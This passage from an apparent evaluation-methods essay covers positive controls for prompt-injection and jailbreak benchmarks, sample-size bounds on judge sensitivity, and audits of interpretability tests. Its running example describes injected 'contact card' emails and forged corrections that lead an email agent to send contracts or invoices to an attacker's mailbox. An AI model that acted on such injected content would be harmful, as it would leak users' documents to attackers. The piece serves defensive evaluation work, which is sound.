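As before, the evaluators confirm each success in the attacker's mailbox, not with the judge or the log it reads.

When evaluators have no mailbox to inspect, they can write a separate check for each case. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a prompt injection benchmark, each check is a yes-or-no rule about the agent's tool calls, their arguments and the emails it sent. The benchmark scores the attack separately from the user's task. When success depends on free text, a rule first extracts the relevant field, such as the body of one email. A language model then answers a specific question about that field three times, and the benchmark uses the majority answer.

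The design counts a check that raises an error as false, so a crash looks the same as a failed attack. Evaluators who use it to confirm controls should record errors separately.

Evaluators should also repeat the task without the attack, because the model sometimes meets the attacker's goal anyway. *LongPIBench* (2026) measures this with a "no attack" condition. On its email-summary task, deepseek-llm-7b-chat met the attacker's goal 2% of the time with no injection, compared with 34–79% under six simple attacks. If the contract reaches the attacker's mailbox when there is no contact card in the inbox, something is wrong with the test environment, and the control's successes are little evidence that the attack works.

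### When the control itself does not work

An experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows why confirmation matters even for a control designed to succeed. The paper studies sparse autoencoders, which break down a language model's internal activity into simpler features. Researchers often label a feature with the word most strongly associated with it. The paper tested 405 of these labels by removing each feature and checking whether this hurt the model's predictions of the labeled word more than its other predictions. The test supported only 45% of the labels. Either the rest were misleading, or the test missed real effects.

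The paper therefore added a positive control, which removed a direction in the model's activity instead of a feature. According to a calculation, this direction should influence the prediction of the labeled word. The control counted as having the wrong effect if predictions of that word worsened less than other predictions.

| Model and layer | Control had the wrong effect | Test detected the control |
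|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 0% | 79% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 0% | 100% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 19% | 55% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 93% | 7% |

On layer 8 of the larger model, the control failed in 93% of cases. The test had almost nothing to detect there, so the last column is not good evidence that it barely works on that layer. The paper used the control only where it had the wrong effect less than 10% of the time, which left the two layers of the smaller model. In those layers the test detected 90% of the controls but supported only 40% of the labels, so low sensitivity seems to explain little of the shortfall. However, the features may have weaker effects than the controls, and the test could be worse at detecting weaker effects.

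The paper acknowledges that its measures of validity and detection come from the same score. Choosing the layers where the score had the right sign made a high detection rate more likely. The email evaluators would make a similar mistake if they used the judge to decide which contact cards worked, because they would discard the successes that the judge missed.

### Sample size and the pass threshold

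One detected success is enough to rule out a fault that hides every success of that kind. Evaluators need a larger sample to rule out a fault that hides only some of them. If the pipeline detects all n of n confirmed successes, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its sensitivity is the value L for which

L^n = 0.05

If the pipeline detects all 10 successes, the lower bound on its sensitivity, L, is about 0.74, because a pipeline with a sensitivity of 74% would detect all 10 only 5% of the time. The last column of the table is the 3.0% upper bound from 0 recorded successes in 100 attempts, divided by L.

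| Confirmed successes detected | Lower bound on sensitivity | Upper bound on the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 55% | 5.4% |
| 9 of 10 | 61% | 4.9% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% | 4.0% |
| 18 of 20 | 72% | 4.1% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% | 3.4% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% | 3.1% |

Each figure in the last column combines two 95% bounds, so the overall confidence may be as low as 90%. Ten or 20 successes are enough for most purposes. Going from 20 to 59 improves the final bound by only about 0.3 percentage points, so more test attacks or a different control would be a better use of the effort.

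The calculation assumes that the successes are independent. Evaluators who use twenty copies of one email learn little about how the pipeline handles others, so they should vary the wording, the sender and the document the user wants to send. Even then, the bound is on the pipeline's sensitivity to contact cards, and it applies to forged corrections only as far as the second requirement holds.

Evaluators should choose the pass threshold before they see any results, or they may be tempted to excuse a miss. Requiring 20 of 20 is too strict, because a pipeline with 95% sensitivity would fail 64% of the time. If the threshold is 18 of 20, the same pipeline passes 92% of the time, and one with 70% sensitivity passes less than 4% of the time.

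Researchers should also write down in advance what they will do if the control fails. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* had an analysis plan that stated when it would withdraw its main claim about features. It changed several parts of the method after the first run, but it lists each change and the original result. Disclosing the changes is weaker than following the plan, but it lets readers see that the claim held before and after them.

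### Running the control with the test

The evaluators should run the contact cards and the forged corrections together in random order, with the same version of the agent and the same limits on steps and cost. If they ran the controls a week earlier, an update to the model or the mail software could break the pipeline after the controls had passed. Sending a contract should also take about as many steps as sending invoices. If it takes far fewer, the controls could finish within a limit that cuts the test attacks short. Human judges shouldn't know which cases are controls.

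The number of attempts needed depends on how often the card works. If it succeeds 70% of the time, the evaluators need about 29 attempts to get 20 confirmed successes. The unsuccessful attempts don't count against the pipeline.

### Reading the outcomes

In the table, a control passes if the pipeline detects enough of its confirmed successes and fails if it doesn't.

| Control | Test attacks | What the result suggests | What to do next |
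|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | No recorded successes | Missed successes are a less likely explanation for the zero | Run the test attacks without the defense to see whether they are too weak |
| Passes | Some recorded successes | Some test attacks probably get through | Check the recorded successes for false positives |
| Fails | No recorded successes | The zero is uninterpretable | Find the fault |
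| Fails | Some recorded successes | The pipeline detects some successes and misses others, so the ASR is probably too low | Find the fault, and check the recorded successes |
| Never succeeds | Any result | The evaluators have learned nothing about sensitivity | Try another candidate |

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* also reports a failed positive control, from an audit of a published tool that tracks how a model's interpretation of a math problem changes as it reasons. The control joined two separate solutions to the same problem, so it contained a real restart that the tool should have detected. The researchers could only run the tool with a smaller language model than the original, and its AUC on the control was 0.39, worse than chance. They blamed the smaller model and drew no conclusion about the tool, even though they had its scores for several other conditions.

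If the email agent's control fails because the judge can't look up contact names, the evaluators can repair the judge and rescore the saved logs. If the fault is in delivery, they have to run the test attacks again. Either way, a pass on the contact card is now weaker evidence that the pipeline works, because they debugged the pipeline until the card passed. One of the reserve candidates would be a good fresh control.

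### A control that defeats the defense

A control that succeeds against the complete defended system is the best check on the pipeline, but it is also a working attack. Suppose the contact card succeeded in 20 of 28 attempts and the pipeline detected all 20 successes. The evaluators would have good reason to believe their result of 0 successes in 100 attempts with forged corrections, but they would also know that an attacker using the contact card can steal a contract from the agent about 71% of the time.

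The evaluators should report both results. A headline that gives only the zero would mislead readers about the system, even though the figure is correct for forged corrections. Pooling them wouldn't help, since the combined rate of 20 in 128, or 16%, depends mainly on how many controls the evaluators happened to run.

The developers will want to fix the weakness, perhaps by having the agent ask the user to confirm any new contact. The fix changes the agent and removes the evaluators' control. The confirmation also adds a turn to the conversation, which could interfere with the delivery software or the judge. The evaluators therefore need to repeat the test on the new version with a different control. They can keep the old version and its contact cards to check that later changes haven't broken the judge, but by then the cards will be familiar attacks.

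Publishing the control could help attackers before the fix reaches users. Evaluators can instead describe how the control differs from the training attacks and give the full text only to the developers and trusted reviewers. MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks, similarly withholds the attack prompts in its jailbreak benchmark but makes them available to authorized reviewers.

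### When no known attack succeeds

If every candidate fails against the defended agent, the evaluators have to create a success artificially. They can write a log in which the agent saves the attacker's address and sends the invoices, then give it to the judge. A log written by hand may be tidier than a real one, so it is better to copy the format of an actual run. They can also run the forged corrections on the original model, though this leaves out the defense, or train a known weakness into a copy of the defended model, though this may change the defense.

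Another option is to have the user request the action the attacker wants. The user tells the defended agent that the accountant has a new address, gives the attacker's address, and asks the agent to save the contact and send the invoices. A useful agent should comply, which sends the invoices to the attacker's mailbox while the defense is on. The log of the agent's actions should look much like the log of a successful forged correction. This option is a suggestion, not an established method, but it resembles the control in *When Binaries Talk Back* that checks whether a system can still obey a legitimate request.

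The user's request doesn't test whether malicious emails reach the agent. To check this, the evaluators can put a harmless, unique phrase in each forged correction and confirm that the phrase appears in the text the model received. Together, the two checks cover delivery, action, judging and counting. They could still miss a fault that arises only when the defended agent acts on a malicious email, for instance if it then sends the invoices by a different route.

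### A paired benchmark without confirmed controls

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses a paired design that provides some of the same information. Maple and colleagues sent 264 harmful requests in 11 categories to eight models, first in plain form and then rewritten by jailbreaks. The same automated judge scored both sets of responses, rating 11.08% unsafe for the plain requests and 18.65% unsafe under attack. Maple and colleagues call this 7.57-percentage-point difference the Resilience Gap.

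The pairing holds the harmful goal and the judge constant, so a rise in unsafe responses under attack can't come from asking for something worse. The plain requests also show that the pipeline can report unsafe responses, though in some categories there is very little evidence of this. The baseline for violent crimes was 1.56%, or three of 192 responses.

The plain requests are not confirmed positive controls. Maple and colleagues kept requests that had drawn an unsafe response from at least two of 12 models, then favored those that most of the models had answered safely. But they relied on the judge to determine which responses were unsafe. Two people reviewed the final candidates to choose clear requests that were suitable for rewriting, not to check the judge's labels. A request that all 12 models answered safely could therefore have qualified if the judge had mislabeled two of the responses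 as unsafe.

The baseline also can't show whether the judge detects a successful attack that turns the response into encoded text or a story. Validation revealed a limitation of this general kind in the judge used by Maple and colleagues, who then excluded one of their 12 attacks and, with it, a whole attack category.

Maple and colleagues also compared the judge with human labels on 859 responses. The judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The labeled set has no examples of two of the 12 attacks, so the judge's error rate is unknown for at least one attack in the published results. They chose the judge using the same labeled set, so its measured error rates may be too low.

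The judge's false positive rate of 37.9% on the labeled responses can't hold across the whole benchmark. If the judge flagged 37.9% of all safe responses and a larger share of unsafe ones, it would flag at least 37.9% of all responses, but it flagged only 18.65% of the responses to attacks. The labeled responses must therefore differ from the rest, perhaps because they include fewer obvious refusals. The judge's sensitivity of about 84% may not hold across the benchmark either.

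Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 produced fewer unsafe responses under attack than at baseline. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may not have understood the rewritten requests, the judge may not have understood the responses, or the models may have recognized the jailbreaks and refused. They say their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

Positive controls could test whether the judge is missing unsafe responses. For each attack, evaluators would collect responses in the form the attack produces, have people confirm that they are unsafe, and count how many the judge detects. A benign-task control could test whether the models understood the requests. Evaluators would rewrite harmless requests in the same way as the harmful ones and check whether the models complete them. If the judge detected the unsafe responses but the models refused the harmless requests,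 the models would probably be reacting to the form of the jailbreak. In future work, Maple and colleagues plan to separate refusals triggered by the jailbreak from refusals triggered by the harmful request.
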